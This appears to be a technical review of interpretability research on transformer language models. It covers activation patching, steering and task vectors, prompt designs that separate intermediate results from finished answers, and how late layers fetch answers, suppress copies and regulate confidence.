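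In another test, the model had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger vector. Its accuracy reached 83% at layer 3 but averaged 47% at layers 15 to 30, where guessing would give 50%. This comparison is more reliable than asking the model whether it notices a vector at all, because an early vector increased "yes" answers to that question and to unrelated ones, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, by almost exactly the same amount.

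Hahami and colleagues give two reasons for the late failures. One is that too few layers remain to turn the disturbance into an answer, and their evidence supports this. In a version with five sentences and a vector added at layer 2, the logit lens gave the right answer 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

Their other reason is that the network gradually dampens the disturbance. They did find that it shrinks as it passes through later layers. But dampening should weaken early vectors more than late ones, because early vectors pass through more layers.

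The researchers scaled every vector to the same length before multiplying it by a chosen strength. If the stream grows with depth, as it does in the larger Llama 3.1 model that Csordás and colleagues studied, the same strength disturbs a late layer less relative to the stream's size. The vectors were also applied at earlier tokens, so they could affect the answer only through the remaining attention layers. The late failures therefore don't show that steering the final position would fail too.

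Replacing a whole late state can work where adding a vector fails because the replacement already encodes the answer. Suppose adding a vector to the seventh sentence at layer 2 makes the model answer "7". Copying the final-position state after the last layer from that run into a run without the vector will make the second run answer "7" too. Adding the same vector to the seventh sentence after the last layer would not change the answer.

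Addition isn't inherently weaker than replacement. Adding the full difference between two states gives exactly the same result as replacing one with the other:

$$h^{\text{corrupted}} + (h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{corrupted}}) = h^{\text{clean}}$$

A steering vector is usually much shorter than the full difference that patching adds to the residual stream, and it may point in another direction. Suppose adding the full difference after the last layer shifts the logit difference by 6.5. A steering vector a tenth as long and a fifth as aligned with the answer direction would shift it by about 0.13 if the normalisation stayed fixed. If the vector were added at an earlier layer, later layers could respond to it and produce a much larger change.

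*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested both addition and replacement on up to 36 models, with tasks that included naming capitals, forming the past tense and translating words. A function vector combines the average outputs of selected attention heads and is added to the stream. A task vector is the whole state from a prompt with five worked examples, and it replaces the state in a prompt without examples. The table shows how often each method came close to the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt.

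| Method | Reached half of that accuracy | Reached 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% of model-task pairs | 20% |
| Function vector, after a search over settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

The search tried different numbers of heads. It also multiplied the function vector by up to 64, because the vector can be short compared with the residual stream. The best layer varied widely across models and tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer. Task vectors often worked well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers. The table doesn't isolate the effect of replacing a state instead of adding to it, since the two kinds of vector contain different information.

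Task vectors also show why a perfect patching score near the output can be useless for steering. Suppose we take the final-position state from a prompt that ends by asking for the capital of France and patch it into a prompt that asks for the capital of Japan. At a suitable earlier layer, the patch can transfer the task of naming capitals while the model still looks up Japan's capital. After the last layer, it makes the model answer "Paris".

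## How can the choice of prompts distinguish a finished answer from an earlier step?

If two prompts differ in both the question and the material it refers to, a patch that moves only the question gives a different answer from one that moves the finished result. Suppose the source prompt, whose run supplies the state, asks for the capital of France, and the receiving prompt asks which continent Japan is on. A patch at the final position can then lead to three answers:

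- "Asia", the receiving prompt's own answer, if the patch changes nothing that matters
- "Paris", the source prompt's own answer, if the patch moves the finished answer
- "Tokyo", a combined answer, if the patch moves only the question and later layers apply it to Japan

"Tokyo" is the informative result because neither prompt produces it without the patch. Simpler pairs of prompts can't reveal it:

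| What differs | Example (source → receiver) | Patch moves only the question | Patch moves the finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Capital of France → continent of France | "Paris" | "Paris" |
| Country | Capital of France → capital of Japan | "Tokyo", as without a patch | "Paris" |
| Both | Capital of France → continent of Japan | "Tokyo" | "Paris" |

If the prompts differ only in the question, recovery reaches 1 as soon as information about the question gets to the final position, and all later layers score the same. If they differ only in the country, recovery there stays at 0 until the model has looked up the capital. The same model can therefore give different recovery curves at the same position, as GPT-2 small did in the two John and Mary experiments.

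### The ORION study

*Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025) applied this design to 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Its collection of tasks, ORION, has 15 datasets, including questions about short stories, translation, Python code and facts. Within each dataset, any question can be asked about any material, so the combined answer always exists. Many collections of facts don't meet this requirement because some questions don't apply to some subjects, such as a question about the capital city of a person.

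In one task, the model has to give the city, the main character's name or the character's job from a story. The table shows the results when Variengien and Winsor patched the final position in the 32-layer Pythia-2.8B. Probabilities are relative to the model's usual probability for a correct answer.

| Layer patched | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| Before 13 | The receiver's own, at its usual probability |
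| 15–16 | The source's question applied to the receiver's story, as accurately as on ordinary prompts |
| After 27 | The source's own, at over 80% of its usual probability |

(The paper's definitions of the boundary layers swap the labels of the first and last regions, but its text and plot agree with this table.)

The standard recovery score compares only the source's answer with the receiver's and must reach 1 after the last layer, so it would rank the last region highest. At layers 15 and 16, the model favors a third answer, which the score leaves out. If the patch made the other two answers equally unlikely, and the two unpatched logit differences were equal and opposite, recovery would be about 0.5. That would look like a half-finished answer, although the patch has moved the whole question and the model has not yet looked anything up.

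The combined answer appeared abruptly between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model interprets the question over several layers at the question's tokens, and that attention then moves the result to the final position. If so, the model has already worked out what the question means by the time the result reaches the final position at layer 15.

Variengien and Winsor found this pattern in 98 of the 106 model-task pairs where the model was right more than 70% of the time. In those 98, the combined answer reached at least 70% of the usual probability at the best layer. The pattern also appeared when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the patched state doesn't depend on the order of the text.

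An earlier version of the paper, Variengien and Winsor's *Look Before You Leap* (2023), also reports a summary score, which exceeds 85% in 91 of the 106 combinations. This is less impressive than it looks because the score averages the success of three patches, one from each region, and the architecture guarantees success in the first region if the chosen layer is early enough and in the last region if it is late enough. A model that never gave the combined answer could still score about 67%. The preprint acknowledges that stricter thresholds would make those two parts of the test trivial.

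A patched run mixes two prompts, so later layers might process it unnaturally. To check this, Variengien and Winsor wrote the source's question under the receiver's story and ran that prompt normally. Average direct effects in the patched run were within 12% of those in the normal run, although only 57% of the most important components were the same. Ordinary prompts shared only 18% of their most important components on average. Some attention heads helped retrieve the city only when it was a particular one, such as Cusco. The three regions therefore show at what depth the model looks up the answer, but not which components look it up.

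Patching the middle layers can also be used to correct a model's wrong answers. Variengien and Winsor cut Pythia-12B's accuracy to 15.5% by inserting a Russian sentence, repeated seven times, that placed the story in a different city. Patching in the middle-layer state from a single clean prompt raised accuracy to 97.5%.

### Arithmetic with months and weekdays

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" These questions have two inputs, a starting month and an offset, so a patch can have four different results. Suppose the source asks for three months after January and the receiver for one month after July:

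| What the patch moves | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | August |
| The offset | October |
| The starting month | February |
| The finished answer | April |

On the weekday version of the task, patching the whole final-position state at layer 15 transferred the offset but not the starting day 81% of the time. From around layer 18, patching mostly produced the source's answer instead.

The paper's example of the layer 15 result is a patch from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday", which gives Saturday. We can't tell from this pair which input moved, because Saturday is both two days after Thursday and five days after Monday. If prompts are paired randomly, this coincidence should affect about one pair in seven. Roughly another one in seven should have offsets that lead to the same day, so the patch would appear to succeed even if it did nothing. Neither coincidence is common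 enough to explain 81%.

Patching the whole state at the final position never cleanly moved the starting day alone. The offset arrives there first, so patching any state that contains the starting day moves the offset too. To separate them, Feucht and colleagues used a trained search to find small sets of directions in the state and copied only those. Just before layer 18's MLP, copying eight directions moved the starting day alone in 98.7% of test pairs, and copying another set moved the offset alone in 98.5%. Just after the MLP, copying a third set moved the finished result in 98.3%.

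This is good evidence that the MLP layer combines the two inputs. The increments of a recovery curve could not have shown this. The separation was much weaker for ordinary sums, where the corresponding figures for the two inputs were 62% and 64%.

### Pointers to an answer

The intermediate result can also be a pointer, meaning information about where the answer is in the prompt. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to state what one character believes a container holds. In one example, the receiving story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is "coffee". The source story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so the right answer is "tea", which comes first.

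In the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct, patching the final token at layers 34 to 52 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer". The patch had moved a reference to the first drink, which later layers used to look up the first drink in the receiving story. Moving only the question would have left the answer at "coffee", because the questions in both prompts are about the same character and container. After layer 56, the patch produced "tea" in all 80 test cases.

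Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, designed prompts that can distinguish a moved question from a moved pointer in a single experiment. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, a 36-layer model that takes images and text, a strip of panels that each contain a shape and a letter. The prompt asks for the letter inside a given shape. The source and receiver differ in both the image and the requested shape, and five possible results of a patch correspond to five different letters:

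| What the patch moves | Letter the model gives | Result at the final token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The receiver's own answer | At least 99.6% of cases up to layer 20 |
| The location of the right panel | The letter at that location in the receiver's image | Main answer at layers 23–29 |
| The requested shape | The letter inside that shape in the receiver's image | At most 6.2% at any layer |
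| The arrangement of the shapes | The letter where the receiver's shape is in the source image | At most 6.2% at any layer |
| The finished answer | The source's own answer | At least 95% from layer 30 |

The final token therefore seems to receive the location of the right panel, not the question. Gandikota and colleagues found that the model computes the location earlier, at the token that names the shape. Sixteen attention heads in layers 15 to 21 do most of this computation. Patching their outputs at that token changed the final answer to the letter at the source's location in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers.

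### When the source's answer is still unfinished

A patch can produce the source's answer even if the patched state doesn't yet contain that answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses prompts such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about one of the pairs. If the source's answer is "pie" and the patched model answers "pie", the patch may have moved the word itself or a pointer to it. Later layers could follow such a pointer because "pie" also appears in the receiving prompt.

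Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by changing the source's answer to "cod", which the receiving prompt doesn't mention. In Gemma 2 2B, a patch at the last layer before retrieval could transfer answers like "pie" but not "cod". A patch one layer later transferred both. The earlier state therefore contained a pointer, which for "cod" had no target in the receiving prompt. The transfer of "cod" at the later layer also rules out the explanation that the model avoids words missing from its prompt.

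Llama-3.1-8B's answers to month questions are unfinished in a different way. For the question of which month is six months after August, the number 14 appears at layer 18 (six plus eight, because August is the eighth month), and later layers turn it into February. A patch into another month question can't reveal this, because the later layers turn 14 into February there too. Feucht and colleagues therefore patched into sums such as "3+5=". Over 60% of the time, the model answered with the number computed for the month question, such as 14, or with that number plus 100. The patch never made the model answer with a month, but it copied only selected directions in the state, so the rest of the state might already have contained some information about February.

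### Scores that miss the combined answer

Using prompts that differ in two ways helps only if the score separately counts answers that combine a value from each prompt. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) patches states between addition problems and counts a success only if the model gives the source's total. If a patch moved just one of the source's numbers, the model might add it to a number from the receiving prompt. That answer would count as a failure, just like the result of a patch that did nothing.

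*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) patches states from a task with two sentiment labels into multiple-choice questions. After patches at early layers, the model still chooses among the question's options, but patches at later layers make it give a sentiment label. That label could be the finished answer for the source text, or the model could be judging the sentiment of the multiple-choice question. Counting how often the output is a sentiment label doesn't distinguish these two cases.

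The recovery score in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* avoids this problem because a patch that only reinserts the source's largest number can't raise the expected answer's logit.

### Wrong guesses and mismatched states

The researcher has to guess the intermediate result before writing the prompts, because the prompts must make that result lead to a distinct answer. Earlier work had suggested that models find a paired item, such as Ann's drink, by its position in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested prompts with 20 pairs and found that position predicted the patched model's answer well near the ends of the list but only about 20% of the time in the middle. The model also used the other word in the pair and the direct pointer to the answer.

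A simulation based on position alone matched the patched model's output probabilities with an average similarity of 0.44, below the 0.50 obtained by assigning equal probabilities. Including all three mechanisms raised the similarity to 0.95. Answers that match none of the predictions may point to a missing hypothesis, so they are worth counting separately.

The combined answer may also never appear because the steps overlap. Larger models showed little sign of it on ORION's simplest task, which is to copy a letter that followed the same pattern earlier in the prompt. Variengien and Winsor suggest that these models bring in the pattern and search for its earlier occurrence at the same layers, so no single layer contains the question without part of the search. ORION includes only questions about one attribute at a time, so it doesn't show whether more complicated questions have such clear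 stages.

A patch can fail even when the information is present, because the patched state doesn't fit the rest of the run. In another experiment, Prakash and colleagues used a source story in which one character can see what the other does and a receiving story in which that character can't. A successful patch changes the answer from "unknown" to a drink. Patching the sentence about who can see whom worked at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. At layers 24 to 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching both together did.

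Prakash and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch. The model marks the sentence with a label and later uses a copy of that label at the question to find the sentence again, so patching only the label or only the copy makes them incompatible. The joint patch is partly guaranteed to succeed because it replaces most of the positions where information about visibility could differ. But its success does show that tokens can contain relevant information even when patching them at layers 24 to 31 fails.

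## When do layers near the output do real computation?

A layer near the output does real computation if what it writes depends on the prompt and changes the prediction. Researchers have found late layers that copy the answer from another position, choose between candidate answers, or adjust how confident the prediction is. A high score from residual stream patching is not evidence for or against any of these.

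### A test for late computation

Let $o_l = a_l + m_l$ be everything that layer $l$ adds to the stream at the final position. The layer computes something relevant to the difference between two prompts if it meets three conditions:

1. Its output $o_l$ differs between the clean and corrupted runs.
2. That difference depends on relevant information the layer reads.
3. Replacing $o_l$ with its value from the other run changes the answer, even though the stream before the layer stays the same.

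If $F$ is the score after the remaining layers have run, the third condition requires a nonzero value for

$$F(h_{l-1}^{\text{clean}} + o_l^{\text{clean}}) - F(h_{l-1}^{\text{clean}} + o_l^{\text{corrupted}})$$

An idle layer fails the first condition. The weights are the same in both runs, so any difference in a layer's output comes from its input. The second condition concerns which input caused the difference. An attention layer that reads the changed token brings in new information. An MLP layer that only amplifies an answer already in the stream also meets the first and third conditions. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by changing one input at a time, for example by blocking attention to the changed token.

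Like layer-output patching, the test misses layers that write the same vector on both prompts. Ablation can reveal those layers.

### Fetching the answer

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". They combined 15 countries with 15 templates and read the final position with the logit lens. With layers numbered 0 to 11, the country's name becomes visible there only at layer 9, and the capital ranks above it from layer 10.

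Path patching showed that heads 9.8 and 10.0 contribute most to the right answer. Both attend to the country's name and copy it to the final position. Head 9.8 also does part of the lookup, because its weights can turn a country's vector into a set of likely tokens that includes the capital. Both heads pass the test because their outputs depend on the country they attend to, and corrupting those outputs lowers the capital's logit with the other heads held fixed.

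The evidence about layer 10's MLP is less direct. The capital overtakes the country only after this MLP writes its output, so the output must help. But applying the readout to that output alone gives both words a probability of about zero. Lv and colleagues therefore express the output as a weighted sum of the MLP's inputs plus a constant vector. If we consider only the directions for the two words, the constant vector points almost exactly from the country to the capital (its cosine is 0.946, compared with 0.361 for the whole output).

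If that vector is the same for every country, patching the MLP layer's output from a prompt about France into one about Italy would miss it. A prompt that asks for something other than a capital might reveal it.

### Choosing between candidates

In the John and Mary task, GPT-2 small has two late heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the right answer's logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why a model would have such heads. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps "war" become the top prediction.

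On ordinary web text, copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect, measured by removing everything else the head does and checking how much the model's predictions changed. Most of the head's effect on the loss (the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) reached the output without passing through later layers.

The head lowers the loss on ordinary text, but it looks harmful in the John and Mary task because the right answer there is a name from the prompt. Lv and colleagues found that the same two heads also suppress the country's name in the capital task, where that name is a wrong answer.

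Copy suppression also explains part of self-repair. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main heads that copy the right name, the two negative heads had less to suppress, and they accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked for heads that suppress the repeated name, which is the wrong answer in this task. In each of three models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, it replaced each head's output with an average and picked the head whose replacement hurt performance most. All three selected heads attend strongly to the repeated name's second mention. Tracing these heads through training showed that suppression develops later than the tendency to copy the name.

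*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applied the tuned lens to four models answering multiple-choice questions and found that the valid options usually reach the top ranks in the first half of the network. The later layers then determine which option ranks first. In Pythia-6.9B, the top option keeps changing on a general knowledge test, and on a sentiment task the average reading favors "positive" until the last layer. These readings show when the choice becomes visible, but not which components make it.

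### Adjusting confidence

In the capital task, the capital's probability drops sharply near the output. Lv and colleagues trace the drop in the last layer to two effects. Most of that layer's attention heads attend to the first token of the prompt, and some of them write common tokens such as "the" and "and". The MLP layer then pushes the stream toward an average of all tokens, weighted by how common they are. When the researchers stopped the heads from attending to the first token and subtracted the MLP layer's constant vector, the capital's average probability rose from 5.53% to 25.93%.

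They suggest that the last layer protects the model against overconfidence, since a confident wrong answer increases the loss sharply during training. But they call their hypothesis about the MLP layer "anecdotal" because they tested it only in GPT-2 models. GPT-2 small also tends to continue these prompts with "not", which is a reasonable continuation. The experiment therefore shows how much the suppression lowers the capital's probability, but not whether the suppression helps on other text.

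Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, provide better evidence of a benefit. They studied "entropy neurons", individual units in the last MLP layer that control how spread out the model's probabilities are. These neurons write large vectors in directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. If $n$ is such a vector, then $W_U n \approx 0$, but adding $n$ makes the stream longer and raises the normalisation scale from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$:

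$$\frac{W_U h}{\sigma} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{W_U (h + n)}{\sigma'} \approx \frac{W_U h}{\sigma'}$$

Entropy neurons act largely through the final normalisation, which shrinks every logit by the same factor, so the tokens keep their order but the probabilities become more even. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues ablated neurons in GPT-2 small with the normalisation either free to change or frozen. Freezing it removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

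Neuron 11.2378, in the last layer of GPT-2 small, limits the model's confidence when text repeats. In one experiment, researchers showed the model a 100-token sequence twice and, during the repeat, prevented the neuron from rising above its average activation in the first pass. The entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

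The neuron also passes the test for late computation. Its activation changes when text repeats, and disabling a layer 5 head that detects repetition lowers the activation considerably.

Using the logit lens on newer models, Curth and colleagues saw the probability of family words dip in the late layers, which may be a similar effect. Entropy falls as the words become readable and rises again at the end, so the last layers must be writing something that spreads the probability out. The researchers suggest that this may improve calibration, meaning how well the model's probabilities match its accuracy, but the readings alone aren't enough to confirm it.

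Phi-4-Reasoning's large drop in accuracy on ten-relation stories doesn't prove that its last layers lose the answer. If the model predicts a blank to fill in, that counts as wrong even if "grandson" still ranks above every other family word. Comparing only the family words would show whether the last layers lose the answer or just change the format.

Late layers can also affect the confidence a model states in words. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated statements of confidence to middle and late layers, mainly MLP layers 24 to 35 in the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But stating "95%" instead of "70%" is a choice between tokens, and the model could make either choice with high or low probability.

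### What each metric can detect

Whether an experiment detects computation in layers near the output depends on how researchers score the output. Suppose a model has only three tokens, and before the last layer their logits are 4 for "Paris", 1 for "Rome" and 2 for "the". The table shows the effects of four things the last layer could do.

| What the last layer does | Logit difference, "Paris" minus "Rome" | Probability of "Paris" | Top token |
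|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 84% | "Paris" |
| Adds 1.5 to "the" | 3 | 60% | "Paris" |
| Halves every logit | 1.5 | 63% | "Paris" |
| Subtracts 2 from "Rome" | 5 | 88% | "Paris" |

Boosting "the" lowers the probability of "Paris" by 24 points but doesn't change the logit difference. The logit difference rises sharply when "Rome" is lowered by 2, which hardly affects that probability. The top token never changes.

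Halving every logit halves the logit difference but may not change recovery. If the last layer halves the logits in the clean, corrupted and patched runs, the factor of one half cancels out of the recovery formula.

Lv and colleagues point to a case of this problem. Earlier researchers had tracked the rank of the right answer and concluded that it stays on top through the last layers. They missed a drop in the answer's probability, which can fall a long way without changing its rank.

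Average loss can also hide changes in confidence. When Baroni and colleagues ablated three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, entropy fell by more than 3% while the loss changed by only 0.1%. A probable reason is that lower entropy reduces the loss when the model is right and increases it when the model is wrong, so the two effects partly cancel. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this cancellation by averaging the absolute change in loss for each token. Direct logit attribution misses entropy neurons because it holds the normalisation fixed.

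### Do the last layers sharpen or flatten predictions?

In contrast to Lv and colleagues, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that the last layers sharpen the prediction. They divide a model's work into four overlapping stages:

- Early layers combine neighboring tokens into words and names.
- The next layers build up features of the text.
- Later layers turn those features into candidate predictions.
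- The last layers remove features that add noise, a stage the paper calls "residual sharpening".

As evidence, they counted two kinds of MLP neurons, classified by output weights. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, while suppression neurons strongly lower a few. Prediction neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers, where entropy generally falls. The researchers also ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block in the second half of the network lowered the entropy of the final prediction, and repeating layers at 80–90% of the model's depth improved benchmark scores.

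The neuron count doesn't show whether the last layers sharpen or flatten the prediction, because lowering a logit sharpens it if the token is unlikely but flattens it if the token is the top one. The repetition experiment is more direct, but a repeated layer gets a state it doesn't normally get, so its effect may differ from its effect in an ordinary run.

Both findings could also be true, each for a different kind of text. Lad and colleagues averaged over random passages, while Lv and colleagues and Curth and colleagues used prompts with one expected answer. The last layers might sharpen most predictions but dampen a few that are already strong.

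Some predictions also become confident only in layers near the output. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers with a final probability of at least 95%. The gap between the top two logits stays at or below 0.3 for the first 85% of the layers, then passes 4 within three layers. A gap of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as likely as the runner-up. Selecting confident answers guarantees a large final gap, but it doesn't explain why the gap appears so late.

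Suppression neurons also appear in looped models, which pass their state through the same block of layers several times. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that in most of these models, the prediction and suppression neurons are in a final block that runs only once. The Ouro family also has them in the repeated block. The pattern suggests that preparing the output is a specialized job, although classifying neurons by their weights doesn't show what they do on a given prompt.

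### Do harder problems use more layers?

Csordás and colleagues regard the second half of a model as refining the current prediction, and they find no sign that models use more of those layers on harder problems. But this refinement can still be real computation, such as choosing "war" over "love", even if no later token uses the result. The disagreement is about whether late layers carry out extra steps when a problem requires them.

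Csordás and colleagues tested this by replacing one token's state at a time with an uninformative average. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and later steps of the calculation did not use deeper layers than earlier steps. They also trained linear maps from the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers.

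Hu and colleagues compared tasks of different difficulty. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layers began to strengthen existing features at 64% of the model's depth for everyday language, 75% for grade-school math and 68% for contest math, so depth use did not rise steadily with difficulty.

These experiments could miss extra computation that late layers do on the answer itself. Csordás and colleagues compared easy and hard math problems by weighting each layer by how much skipping it changed the processing of later tokens. This measure gives little weight to late layers that work only on the current token. Replacing an earlier token's state also can't reveal late-layer computation that uses only information already at the final position.

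The clearest evidence that models can use more depth for harder problems comes from models that Curth and colleagues trained on the family stories. When they updated all the weights, the right answer became readable in later layers for longer chains, especially in larger models. These models also lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When the researchers trained only a small set of added weights in the attention layers, the models kept their language ability, but the answer became readable at about the same depth for short and long chains. Patching still suggested that these models used more layers to combine information for longer chains.

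*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* also argues that harder predictions take more layers. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, words such as "the" first reach the top rank around layer 5 on average, compared with about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For facts with three-token answers, the first token emerges around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

The result for common words may partly reflect lucky guesses. At the first layer, more than 75% of the model's top predictions are among the ten most common tokens. When the final prediction is "the", an early default guess of "the" already matches it and never has to change. Lucky guesses explain the result for multi-token facts less well. There, the later tokens are probably easier to predict because the first one narrows down the answer.

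For current reasoning models, the evidence is mostly correlational. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the share of generated tokens whose logit lens prediction settles only in the last 15% of layers. They sampled 25 responses per question from eight versions of GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 on four math and science benchmarks. Accuracy had an average correlation of 0.687 with the share of late-settling tokens and −0.594 with response length.

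Each of those correlations uses only five points, because the researchers sorted responses into five groups and averaged the accuracy in each. The correlations ranged from −0.657 to 0.976 across models and benchmarks. A token can also settle late because the last layers change its probability without changing which token ranks first, so late settling doesn't necessarily mean extra reasoning.

*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports another correlation, in which features associated with reasoning become easier to distinguish from ordinary processing in the last part of the network. These features respond mainly to mathematical terms at layer 20 and to words that organize an argument at layer 30. Neither correlation shows that removing the late layers' contribution would harm reasoning more on hard problems than on easy ones.
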